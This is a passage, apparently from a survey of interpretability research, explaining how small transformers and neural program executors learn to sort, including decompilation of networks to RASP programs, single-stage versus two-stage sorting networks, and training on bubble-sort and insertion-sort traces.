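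Urdshals and Urdshals tracked the network's complexity with the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, so a lower coefficient means that the parameters can vary more freely without raising the loss much. The coefficient rose while the network learned to sort and fell when the heads split the range. It also fell when they trained the network without weight decay, a common technique that pulls parameters towards zero, so they conclude that training may favour simpler solutions by itself. "Simpler" here describes the arrangement of the parameters, since the network uses next-larger lookup both before and after the split.

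The gaps between numbers in the training lists affect how the heads divide the copying. In the baseline lists, neighbouring numbers in the sorted order are 4.7 apart on average. When Urdshals and Urdshals favoured lists with smaller gaps, lowering the average to 2.2, the heads first split the range into more, shorter stretches. One head's stretches then shrank until the other head copied all the numbers. At that point the diagonal of the first head's output-value matrix turned negative, so when that head read a 5, it lowered the score for writing 5.

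McDougall and other researchers had earlier found such copy suppression in OpenAI's language model GPT-2, where it seems to reduce overconfidence. In the sorting network, it raises confidence. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, the predictions became less confident and the loss rose slightly, but accuracy stayed the same. They suggest that such heads adjust confidence in whichever direction lowers the loss. If a network sorts every list correctly, more confident predictions lower the loss.

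The variance of the gaps matters too, as a selection of their results for networks with two heads shows:

| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance of gaps | Final arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 numbers, small gaps favoured | 2.0 | 1.6 | one head sorts almost alone |
| 10 numbers, small gaps favoured | 2.2 | 2.2 | one head copies, the other suppresses |
| 10 numbers, small gaps favoured | 2.7 | 3.9 | heads split the range |
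| 10 numbers, gaps from 2 to 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | one head sorts almost alone |
| 10 numbers, gaps from 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | one head copies, the other suppresses |
| 10 numbers, gaps from 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | heads split the range |
| 23 numbers, drawn at random | 2.2 | 2.3 | one head sorts almost alone |

At a similar mean gap, more varied lists tend to keep both heads in use. But mean and variance don't fully determine the outcome, because the shorter lists in the last row had nearly the same mean and variance and led to copy suppression.

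Urdshals and Urdshals attribute the number of stretches to the steepness of the scores. If neighbouring numbers in the list are close together, the scores must fall quickly, and they can fall more quickly within a short stretch than across the whole range. Among the networks that split the range, the average steepness multiplied by the average gap stayed almost constant as the average gap varied from about 2 to 18. This fits the explanation, but they did not change the steepness directly to test whether the network would then sort a different range of gaps best.

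### A programming language for transformers

A matrix shows how one head scores pairs of tokens, but describing a whole network as an algorithm requires a notation for how its parts work together. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP for this purpose in 2021. A RASP program works on a whole sequence at once and has three main kinds of operation. "Select" determines which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values there. Together they correspond to an attention head. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward network does.

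A RASP program can find the most frequent letter in a string by selecting all positions, aggregating the letters into a frequency table, and returning the one with the highest count. RASP can also express sorting methods other than next-larger lookup, such as counting how many numbers in the list are smaller than each one. For the list 8, 3, 5, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, which are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, counting from zero.

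Tracr, a program that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can use it to build networks whose algorithms they know in advance.

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a trained transformer is likely to generalise to inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, solves the task at every length. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists sorting and counting among the tasks that fit this conjecture. Transformers also generalise when they copy sequences without repeated tokens, but have difficulty with addition, with copying when tokens can repeat, and with parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s). No RASP-L program is known for these harder tasks. Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to improve training and obtained strong length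 generalisation on addition and parity.

However, *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) points out that training may not easily find the short program, because a large transformer starts with random parameters and so mixes many computations together. Even if a network generalises to longer inputs, we need to look inside it to find out whether it uses a short program.

### From a trained network back to a program

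*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for converting a trained network into a program. Others had recovered programs from networks built by Tracr, but Huang and colleagues used small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They defined a version of RASP, called D-RASP, in which "aggregate" uses the same softmax weights as real attention.

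They begin by rewriting the whole network as a D-RASP program. They prove that an exact translation exists whenever a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation without changing the outputs. But the translation can be enormous, because it needs a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 at the input to 20,000 after the fourth layer. Each head in the fourth layer needs a line for every ordered pair of the 2,000 variables below it, so the four heads together need 16 million lines.

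The next step is pruning, in which a training procedure gradually switches off connections and replaces what they carried with constants. It adjusts these constants and keeps the connections needed to keep the program's predictions close to the network's. Huang and colleagues then try to replace the remaining operations with simple ones from a library, such as "read from the previous position". If none fits, they simplify the tables of scores by setting entries to zero or whole numbers where they can.

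A program passes if it agrees with the network on at least 90 per cent of test inputs. The two agree on an input only if their most likely next token is the same at every step of the answer. The shortest program that passes is selected for each network.

The network they trained to sort has one layer and one attention head, but unlike McDougall's it also has a feed-forward network. They trained it on lists of up to 50 different numbers, drawn from 150 possible values, and it had to write an end token after the last number. Their program for it has five lines.

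1. The first line gives a score to every pair of tokens, using a table like the query-key matrix. The scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one and fall off after that. At the separator, the smallest number in the list gets the highest score.
2. The second line turns the scores into weights and adds up the weight on each token. With the invented scores from the earlier example, the result after a 3 would be 0.95 for 5 and 0.05 for 8.
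3. The third line sharpens this result, so that nearly everything is on 5. It corresponds to the feed-forward network. No operation in the library matched it, so Huang and colleagues worked out what it does by examining sample inputs and outputs.
4. The fourth line uses the sharpened values directly as scores for the next token.
5. The fifth line converts these scores into probabilities with a softmax.

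After the network writes 8, the list contains no larger number. The scores in the first line are all similar, so the weight spreads over many tokens. The third line turns this spread into a high score for the end token, and the output stops. This method is next-larger lookup with a rule for stopping, and it would fail on repeated numbers for the same reason as before.

The network sorted 97.8 per cent of lists correctly at the training lengths and 100 per cent of lists with 51 to 150 numbers. All lists use the same 150 values without repeats, so a longer list has smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers in sorted order, and every pair of numbers in it could have appeared in training. Length is therefore probably an easier test for this task than for addition, where longer inputs require longer chains of carrying.

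### Where extraction succeeds

Huang and colleagues trained networks with many different settings for each task and kept at least the one that generalised best to longer inputs. The best network generalised to longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and copying without repeats, and they recovered a program for each. No network generalised on addition, parity or copying with repeats, and they recovered no program for these three tasks, which are also the hard cases for Zhou and colleagues' conjecture.

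They also tested formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. The network had to predict which symbols could come next. It generalised to strings longer than its training examples in 14 of these languages, and the method recovered a program for 9 of those 14. The method recovered none for the three languages where the network failed to generalise.

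The most striking reduction was for finding the most frequent letter. The full translation of a four-layer network had 16,201,616 lines, and that of a one-layer network had 56. Pruning reduced both to the same three-line program, so the two networks appear to use the same algorithm despite differing greatly in size.

Conversely, a network's method can change within a single training run while its task accuracy stays the same. Huang and colleagues trained a network to copy strings with repeated tokens but no repeated pairs, and extracted different programs from a late checkpoint and the final network. Both versions copied nearly perfectly. The earlier version matched the current and previous tokens in separate operations and added the results, while the final version first combined three tokens into a single variable.

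The link between length generalisation and program extraction is strong but not exact. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight tasks, changing only the random starting point. All ten sorting networks generalised and yielded nearly identical programs. (With two layers, Gatmiry and colleagues found two different ways to sort.) For copying without repeated pairs, all ten generalised but only seven yielded a program. For a task that interleaves three majority votes, two networks yielded programs although none of the ten generalised.

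### What the threshold and the failures leave open

Agreement on 90 per cent of inputs is stricter than it sounds, because a single different token counts as a mismatch. For a list of 75 numbers, that would mean about one differing step in 700, if differences occur independently. Still, the program does not account for what the network does on up to one input in ten.

The pruned sorting program agreed with the network on 95 per cent of lists, and on 90 per cent after the final simplification. The simplified program also sorted only 90 per cent of lists correctly, while the network sorted at least 97.8 per cent correctly in each length range. So on some lists, the details the simplified program leaves out determine whether the answer is right. Two other printed programs, for counting and for the interleaved votes, fell to 86 and 80 per cent agreement with their networks after the final simplification.

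Some of the agreement also comes from fitting. Although the method starts from the network's own parameters, it then trains constants and replacement parts to reproduce the network's outputs. The agreement therefore shows that the remaining parts are enough to produce most of the answers, but the removed parts may still play a role in the original network.

Huang and colleagues attribute most failed extractions to the network itself. If a network relies on heuristics that work only at the training lengths, it has no short program to extract. They accept that the method can also miss a program that exists, for example if a linear operation cannot replace layer normalisation. This problem arose in five languages on which the networks were perfectly accurate at every tested length.

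One of the five failures is on the language of brackets nested up to three deep. The method recovered programs for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, all of which compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The same approach would work at depth three, so a short program for the task exists. Either the network learned such a program and the method failed to recover it, or the network learned something more complicated.

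Huang and colleagues also looked at six networks that were right on at least 99.4 per cent of inputs up to length 50 but did badly on the longest ones. The original test required a program to reproduce the networks' behaviour at all lengths, including their errors on long inputs. When Huang and colleagues required agreement only up to length 50, three of the six passed the stage at which they had failed. A network that fails extraction at all lengths may therefore still use a simple method at the training lengths. For the other three, agreement stayed close to zero after linear operations replaced layer normalisation, even though the original networks almost always answered correctly at these lengths.

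## Two-layer transformers that learn two different ways to sort

Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer sorting networks from different starting points, and all ten yielded nearly the same program. The two-layer networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained, which had one more layer than the task needs, did not all learn to sort the same way.

Each layer has one attention head and a feed-forward network, and the networks use no position codes. Most of the networks learned to sort lists of 16 different numbers between 1 and a maximum $N$, usually 128, 256 or 512. Networks with the same settings trained on the same lists in the same order and differed only in their random initial parameters. The comparison covers the networks that learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly.

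Gatmiry and colleagues call a network's solution single-stage if the network still sorts without its second attention layer, and two-stage if it does not. Hardly any networks fell in between. No network can sort without its first attention layer. Two-stage networks sort almost perfectly at every length up to $N$, where the list contains every possible number, while single-stage networks get worse as the lists grow.

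Averaging over all the networks would have hidden this split. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar split for addition, where some training runs succeed on longer inputs and others fail, so the average accuracy is typical of neither group.

### Reading the list once

In a single-stage network that has just written 3, the first head reads mostly from the next number in sorted order, but also from some of the larger numbers near it. Sometimes the head puts the most weight on the wrong number and the network still writes the right one, so something after the head must correct the choice.

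Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the head picks out a small set of candidates, and that the two feed-forward networks and the final scoring of tokens select among them. They measured the spread of attention directly, but the selection step is a hypothesis they reached largely by elimination. If the second attention layer is unnecessary, only the feed-forward networks and the final scoring remain to make the choice.

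The program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a one-layer network makes the hypothesis more plausible, because in it the feed-forward network selects one number from the candidates that attention collects. But that network also sorted lists much longer than those it was trained on, so reading the list only once does not by itself explain why single-stage networks fail.

### Reading it twice

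In two-stage networks, both heads pick out the next number, the second more accurately. For gaps of average size, the first head reads mainly from the correct number about 86 per cent of the time, and the second about 99.5 per cent. If a network copied the number its head read from most, and errors were independent, it would sort 9 per cent of 16-number lists correctly at the first head's rate and 92 per cent at the second's. The second head therefore still leaves some mistakes for later parts of the network to correct.

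Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the second head is more accurate because the first head gives it an upper bound. Suppose the list is 21, 3, 8, 5, 14 and the network has just written 3. If the first head reads mainly from 8, which is wrong but close, the second head can ignore 14 and 21 and only has to choose between 5 and 8. Its scores then have to be reliable only within a short window, rather than rank all the numbers up to $N$ correctly.

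To test this, they worked out what the second head's scores depend on. The first head has already acted at every position, so its output could affect the second head's query, its keys or both, but it affects almost only the query. The second head gives high scores to input numbers between the number just written and the number that the first head read from at that position.

They also intervened on the first head. With 250 as the number just written, they forced the head to read from a larger number they chose and recorded which number the second head then favoured, averaging over 23 networks. The favoured number usually lay between 250 and the chosen number, and it rose as they raised the chosen number but levelled off at about 300. When they split the first head's attention equally among two, three or four numbers, the favoured number followed the smallest of them. This is useful for sorting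 because the smallest candidate is the most likely to come next.

In these experiments, what the first head reads shifts the second head's search in the way an upper bound would. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that this is why the second head is more accurate, but the experiments do not show it. The pattern also broke down when the chosen number was very close to 250. In long lists the next number is nearly always very close, so the upper bound can help explain success on moderately long lists but not on the longest ones.

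### A division of labour by gap

For the longest lists, Gatmiry and colleagues rely on a different explanation, based on the gap between the number just written and the next one. They argue that the first head mostly handles small gaps and the second head large ones.

Their first piece of evidence is that, as the gap grows, the first head reads less from the unsorted list and more from the separator and the numbers already written, none of which can be the next number. Removing the second attention layer gives similar evidence. Two-stage networks then fail on almost all random lists, but most still get every step with a gap of 1 right. A minority do not, so two-stage networks differ in how they divide the task between the layers.

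The strongest evidence comes from two interventions on 23 two-stage networks, using lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 512. In each, the researchers redirected one head to a number they chose and counted how often the network wrote that number. They redirected the first head in one intervention, but only along the route that bypasses the second head, and redirected the second head in the other.

Redirecting the second head worked almost every time, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first head worked at a gap of 1, though how often varied widely between networks. It worked much less often at a gap of 10 and almost never at a gap of 20. At a gap of 1, either intervention alone was enough on about 20 per cent of inputs on average. The second head can therefore determine the output at any gap. The first head can also determine it directly, but only at small gaps, so the two layers' roles overlap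 when the next number is close.

Even there, its reliability can depend on the numbers involved. In one test without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 was close to chance when the number just written was small, rose steeply around 150 and was nearly perfect above 250. The one-layer networks in the previous section had similarly uneven tables of scores.

### Why lists of 16 hide the difference

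Longer lists from the same range of numbers have smaller gaps. If the numbers run from 1 to 9, a list of three might be 8, 3, 5, with gaps of 2 and 3 in sorted order. A list of six might be 4, 9, 1, 5, 8, 3, with gaps of 2, 1, 1, 3 and 1. A list of nine must contain every number, so all its gaps are 1. In general, for $K$ different numbers between 1 and $N$, the mean gap is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1},$$

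which is 2.5 for lists of three, 1.4 for lists of six and 1 for lists of nine.

Small gaps make the next number harder to pick out. Suppose a head's scores fall by 0.2 for each increase of 1 in the number, and the numbers in the list are evenly spaced with gap $G$. The softmax then gives the correct number a weight of about $1-e^{-0.2G}$. The table shows the results for numbers between 1 and 256. The slope of 0.2 is invented, and the other figures follow from drawing the lists at random.

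| Numbers in the list | Mean gap | Chance that the next three whole numbers are all in the list | Weight on the correct number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 0.02% | 95% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 0.2% | 79% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 12% | 33% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 18% |

Even a short list of 16 random numbers between 1 and 256 contains about one gap of 1 on average, and single-stage networks sort such lists without mistakes. But short lists almost never contain several close candidates at once. The chance that all 16 numbers are consecutive is about $2\times10^{-23}$, so neither the training lists nor any random test would include such a list.

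Gatmiry and colleagues therefore tested networks on crowded lists, made by shuffling runs of consecutive numbers. Single-stage networks could not sort these lists, even when they were no longer than the training lists, but two-stage networks could. In the main experiments, longer lists were always more crowded, so either length or crowding could have caused the failures. The results on short consecutive lists show that crowding alone is enough to cause failures.

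They also varied the length of the training lists, which held numbers up to 256. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 got 89 per cent of the steps right on a fully consecutive list. If errors are independent, they would sort about 3 per cent of such lists without a mistake. Those trained on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, got every step right. Training on more crowded lists therefore removed the fault without a second stage, as expected if the gaps in the training lists caused it.

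This probably also explains why the one-layer network of Huang and colleagues could sort longer lists. Its longest training lists contained 50 of only 150 possible numbers, so their mean gap was about 3, smaller than in the lists of 64 just described.

Practice with small gaps, however, makes networks worse at large ones. Every network handles gaps up to a certain size and then fails abruptly, and this limit falls as the training lists get longer and large gaps become rare. Two-stage networks usually handle larger gaps than single-stage networks trained on lists of the same length, but they have a limit too, so neither kind has learned a comparison that works for any two numbers.

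Earlier work had found both problems without linking them. In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer to sort lists of up to eight numbers. They found that it confused close numbers, such as 53 and 54, and that its attention blurred on lists longer than eight. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that the problems are linked, because longer lists contain more close numbers for the transformer to confuse.

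### Counting the candidates

The blurring can be measured by counting the input numbers that receive more than 4 per cent of a head's attention. At the training length, this count is about 1.5 for both heads of a two-stage network and 3.6 for the first head of a single-stage one. On lists eight times as long, it is 3.1 for the first head of the two-stage network and 8.7 for the single-stage network. The count for the two-stage network's second head grows faster than for its first, reaching about 6 at 16 times the training length. At that length nearly all gaps are small enough for the first head to handle.

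Some spreading is unavoidable for any attention head if the number of items keeps growing. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no item among $n$ can receive a weight above

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

With a difference of 5, for example, no item among 1,000 can get more than 15 per cent of the attention. This limit need not make the sorting networks fail, because their lists contain no repeats and so cannot have more than $N$ numbers. The two-stage networks sort even lists of that length.

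The second stage may be less essential than the comparison so far suggests. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, they found settings in which every network was single-stage, and all of these networks sorted longer lists correctly. Networks with one layer and two heads also sorted longer lists correctly, but networks with one layer and one head did not.

Two heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can pass the other an upper bound. A network can therefore handle long lists without that mechanism. The two heads may instead split up the numbers or the gaps between numbers. Urdshals and Urdshals saw heads split the range of numbers, and argued that this split allows steeper scores. Gatmiry and colleagues report that their networks need both heads, but they don't report what each one does.

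### How the starting values decide the outcome

Since the training lists were the same, the starting values of the parameters must determine which solution a network learns. Gatmiry and colleagues found that they could control the outcome by changing the typical size of those values. They drew the values at random around zero with a standard deviation $\sigma$, which they could set separately for each layer. For each setting, they trained 100 networks on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 128.

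| $\sigma$ in layer 1 | $\sigma$ in layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

The researchers had changed nothing else, so the difference in scale caused the change in outcome. They are less certain why. Larger starting values make the first training adjustments larger, so the layer that has them may develop useful structure sooner. If the first layer learns to sort before the second contributes anything, no errors remain to train the second. In support, they note that the second head of a single-stage network almost never reads from the number the network is about to write, as if training had never shaped it for the task.

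Changing the starting values of both layers together has a less regular effect. About half the networks are two-stage when the values are very small and almost none are when they are very large, but the share goes up and down in between.

Networks are more likely to be two-stage when they sort numbers from a larger range. Nearly all are single-stage with numbers up to 64, while most are two-stage with numbers up to 512. Longer token vectors have the opposite effect. With numbers up to 256, all networks were two-stage when the vectors had 32 entries, and none were when the vectors had 80. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that networks learn to use the second layer when one head has trouble telling neighbouring numbers apart, either because there are many numbers or because short vectors leave little room to separate them.

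Steering a network to the two-stage solution does not guarantee that it will sort longer lists. When the second layer started with much larger values than the first, a few networks counted as two-stage but did worse on long lists. The worst of them relied more on the second layer and showed less division of labour by gap. No two-stage network trained on lists shorter than 16 was perfect at all lengths. Among those trained on lists of four, networks whose first head read more from the unsorted list at a gap of 1 tended to do better on the longest lists, with a correlation of 0.77. The removal test therefore separates networks into useful groups, but a network's behaviour at small gaps predicts its success better than its group does.

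Four-layer networks can depend on one, two, three or all four of their attention layers. When all the layers had the same starting scale, none of 50 networks could sort using only the first attention layer. After the researchers halved the starting scale of the other three layers, 14 of 50 could, and only those 14 failed on longer lists.

### Finding a minimum

Using more layers does not always make a solution more general. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, which is the first step of sorting. The lists contained 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time with repeats allowed. The networks again learned single-stage and two-stage solutions, but now the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

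Each kind has its own weakness. Two-stage networks go wrong when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which becomes common as lists grow. Single-stage networks cope better with those lists but worse with some that contain many copies of a number. Copies are a problem for attention because their weights add up. If the minimum has a score of $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the second-smallest number has a score of $a_2$, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

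$$a_1 - a_2 > \ln n.$$

The difference must be at least 2.3 for ten copies and 4.6 for a hundred. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a second layer helps produce differences this large. They have not yet worked out why the second layer makes crowded lists harder here but easier in sorting.

In a third task, the network receives a set of coin values and an amount, and must keep subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 2, 5 and 8 and an amount of 14, it should write the remainders 6 and 1. As in sorting, networks that depended more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins. But the link was weaker, and the networks formed a continuous range instead of two separate groups.

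How well a solution generalises seems to depend on whether the inputs it handles badly become more common as inputs get longer. Researchers often expect simpler solutions to generalise better, but the tasks together do not support this as a general rule.

### Two algorithms or two implementations

The paper's title includes the phrase "two competing sorting algorithms". Whether that description is right depends partly on what counts as the same algorithm, and there may be no exact answer. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no precise definition can capture the ordinary notion of sameness between algorithms, because people reasonably use different standards for different purposes.

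One of their examples is quicksort, which picks an element of the list, puts smaller elements before it and larger ones after it, and sorts each part the same way. Some versions pick the median of a sample of three elements, and one could use five, seven or more. No single increase seems to create a new algorithm. But once the sample is the whole list, finding its median is practically as hard as sorting, and few people would still call the result ordinary quicksort.

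If we look only at the steps from one output to the next, single-stage and two-stage networks both carry out next-larger lookup. The two methods that Qi and Zhong found differ much more, because their bidirectional network works out which number belongs in the middle of a list without first finding the one before it. The two methods therefore don't produce the same intermediate results.

The networks of Gatmiry and colleagues differ within a single step. One reads the list once and selects from several candidates, while the other reads it twice and uses the first reading to narrow the second. This difference matters a great deal for predicting which networks will fail on crowded lists, or which will still work after a layer is removed.

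Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, measure such differences by degree. They wrote six programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10, and built 100 transformers for each program. They then tested whether the internal values of networks built from different programs were as alike as those of networks built from the same program. A score of 1 means that the programs cannot be distinguished by this comparison. The four programs that begin by sorting the list averaged 0.43 as a group, but their average score against the two that look for duplicates by counting was 0.01. The result depends on how finely the computation is described, so researchers who use this measure still have to make the choice that Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich describe.

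Gatmiry and colleagues did not compare their networks in this way, but they mention a dispute over modular addition. In that dispute, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that two supposedly rival solutions are the same algorithm.

The networks seem better described as using two implementations of next-larger lookup than two different methods. A single-stage network can sort lists it would otherwise get wrong if it has a second head or trains on more crowded lists, which suggests that it needed more precision, not a different method. Two-stage networks also differ in how they divide the work between layers, much as versions of quicksort differ in how they choose a pivot. The removal test cleanly separates networks that need their second attention layer from those that do not, but a network can need an extra part to carry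 out the same method more accurately.

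## Networks trained on the steps of textbook sorting methods

The sorting networks described so far learned mainly from lists and their sorted versions, and most of them arrived at next-larger lookup, which nobody had specified. Researchers have also tried to make networks run bubble sort, either by training them on its individual steps or by letting them change the list only through the moves it uses.

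### Bubble sort from recorded steps

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network to run programs built from smaller subprograms. Its core is a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. When sorting, it receives the two numbers under a pair of pointers and the name of the subprogram it is running. It outputs which subprogram to call next and whether to end the current one. Ordinary code moves the pointers and swaps the numbers.

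The network trains on execution traces, each a complete record of the calls bubble sort makes while sorting a list. The trace for the list 8, 3, 5 contains every comparison, swap and pointer movement of the first sweep. It also contains two more sweeps that change nothing, because this version of bubble sort makes as many sweeps as there are numbers.

After training on 1,216 traces for lists of 2 to 20 digits, the network could sort lists of up to about 60 digits. On longer lists, the pointers took the wrong number of steps in a sweep, and Reed and de Freitas suspected that counting was the problem. A standard recurrent network trained on the same number of examples failed on lists longer than 25 digits.

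### Recursion and a proof

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, traced such failures to the network's memory. The memory resets at the start of each subprogram call, but a whole sweep takes place within one call, so the network can learn to depend on the length of the sweeps in its training data.

They kept the design of the network and rewrote the traces. After one comparison and one move to the right, the subprogram now calls itself to deal with the rest of the list. Each call takes the same few steps whatever the length of the list, so the memory never spans a whole sweep. They trained on 100 traces of lists with only two numbers and tested 30 random lists at each length:

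| Training traces | 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 8 numbers | 90 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| One recursive call | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully recursive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Recursion also made it possible to prove that a network will sort lists of any length. If every call is short, only a limited number of situations can arise, and researchers can test them all. A network that makes the right next call in each one will also sort longer lists correctly, because they only repeat the same situations.

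With ten digits to compare, there were too many situations to check easily, so Cai and colleagues used a variant for the proof. Instead of the numbers, it receives four yes-or-no facts: whether the left number is no larger than the right one, whether each of the two pointers is inside the list, and whether all the sweeps are finished. A single list of ten numbers then covered every situation, and the network passed. They proved a quicksort network correct in the same way.

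The proof applies to the trained network itself, but the network runs bubble sort without error only together with ordinary code that compares the numbers. The network has learned when to swap, move and stop, but it cannot compare two numbers on its own.

### Crossing off finished numbers

Yan and colleagues trained a transformer to do selection sort, with the network comparing the numbers itself. At every stage, they showed it the unsorted list, the numbers already sorted and the correct next number. The training lists had at most eight numbers from 0 to 255. A plain transformer trained this way correctly sorted fewer than 10 per cent of lists of 100 numbers.

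To fix this, the Neural Execution Engine outputs each number along with its position. A small network then adds that position to a mask, which stops attention from reading it again. Selection sort keeps such a record of finished numbers, unlike a method that only looks up the next larger number. The mask covers positions rather than values, so a second copy of the same number should remain available.

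Yan and colleagues report that, with the mask, the selection sort network correctly sorted all test lists of 25, 50, 75 and 100 numbers, even though 40 per cent of the test data consisted of numbers close together. A version trained on the merging step of merge sort did equally well. They did not test lists longer than 100 numbers.

The choice of available operations can also determine how efficient a learned method is. *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020) describes a series of instruction sets for a neural network that sorts, which reduced the running time from the order of $n^3$ to $n^2$ and then to $n \log n$. For a thousand numbers, these are roughly a billion, a million and ten thousand steps.

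### The CLRS benchmark

Researchers had been using different tasks and tests, which made their results hard to compare. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) therefore collected 30 algorithms from a standard textbook in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, including insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort. Insertion sort inserts each number in turn into its place among those already sorted.

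The benchmark trains networks to identify, for each number in a list, the number that comes before it in sorted order. The networks learn from the correct output and from "hints", which are snapshots of the algorithm's state as it runs. Most of the networks tested are graph neural networks, which keep a vector for each number and update it at every step using the other numbers' vectors. The training lists have 16 numbers, and the test lists have 64.

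| Algorithm | Message-passing network, length 16 | Length 64 | Memory network, length 16 | Length 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 96.7% | 19.8% | 94.4% | 71.4% |
| Bubble sort | 94.5% | 5.3% | 92.6% | 73.6% |
| Heapsort | 94.3% | 10.9% | 54.0% | 68.0% |
| Quicksort | 95.7% | 11.3% | 93.2% | 73.1% |

These scores measure the share of individual links between numbers that a network gets right, not the share of whole lists. If its errors were independent, even a network scoring 74 per cent would almost never get all 64 links in a list right.

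Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, investigated whether such a network follows its hints at all by training the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort. The network's error on the final output fell quickly, while its error on the hints barely changed.

After every step, they also applied the part of the network that reads out the final answer. The answer was already correct after four steps for 32 of 64 lists, and after ten steps for 52. Insertion sort finished none of these lists before step 14. The network was therefore computing the sorted order by some other method, which the test does not identify. However, their error curves cover 1,000 training steps, whereas Veličković and colleagues trained for 10,000, and the hints might have had more influence later.

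### Trace training in 2026

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that has much less freedom to depart from insertion sort. Numbers can move only between neighbouring positions. Each position carries one of six labels, such as "left element of the current comparison". The network must round its labels to exact codes after every step, so it cannot carry other information from one step to the next. As in the proof by Cai and colleagues, the network is given the result of each comparison and does not have to compute it.

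This network was trained only on lists of 16 numbers, and it sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers. This result depended on a separate training signal for whether the current number had reached its place. Without that signal, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16, although the traces still specified the correct label and number for every position at every step.

Networks trained on traces can therefore sort reliably as of 2026, but this example depends on a design made for one algorithm. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) still describes larger inputs as a critical challenge for networks meant to learn many algorithms. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts the benchmark's traces into text, so researchers can also train language models on them.

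### A network that can only swap neighbours

In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) restricted the network's actions and gave it no traces. Their transformer has a single attention head and no feed-forward network. At each step, it sees the current arrangement of the numbers 1 to 6, or 1 to 8, and chooses two neighbours to swap. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to rewards. The network received a reward of 1 if the swap completed the sorting and a penalty of 0.001 otherwise.

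The researchers trained 475 networks with token vectors of 2 to 128 entries. They found that larger numbers tend to get higher attention scores in the last row, so that row approximately encodes the order of the whole list. The networks then tend to swap the neighbouring numbers whose scores differ most.

Accuracy here is the share of all arrangements for which the network chooses a correct swap. With vectors of more than 16 entries, 99.2 per cent of the networks for six numbers were perfect, but only 37.4 per cent of the networks for eight were. The internal order kept improving until the vectors had about 30 entries, well beyond the size at which accuracy levelled off. Even then, the scores put only 87 per cent of pairs in the right order for six numbers, and 78 per cent for eight among the accurate networks, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

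A network can thus choose correctly every time while its internal order has about two of 15 pairs wrong, or six of 28. The rule for choosing swaps is also approximate. It predicts about 76 per cent of the choices of accurate networks, so something else in these networks must account for the other correct choices. The network's choice is among the rule's top two candidates in more than 90 per cent of cases.

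Bhalla and colleagues describe the task as "bubble-sort-style", but allowing only adjacent swaps does not guarantee bubble sort, because insertion sort can use the same swaps, as in the network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos. Counting swaps would not distinguish the methods either, because any method that only swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order needs the same number of swaps for a given list.

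These networks cannot run bubble sort, because their only input is the current arrangement. If bubble sort starts with 2, 1, 4, 3, it first swaps the 2 and the 1. If it starts with 4, 2, 1, 3, it reaches 2, 1, 4, 3 in the middle of a sweep, and next swaps the 4 and the 3. The correct swap depends on how far the sweep has got, and the network has no record of that. The network approximately follows a different algorithm, which swaps wherever in the list the difference is largest.

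### Practising one step

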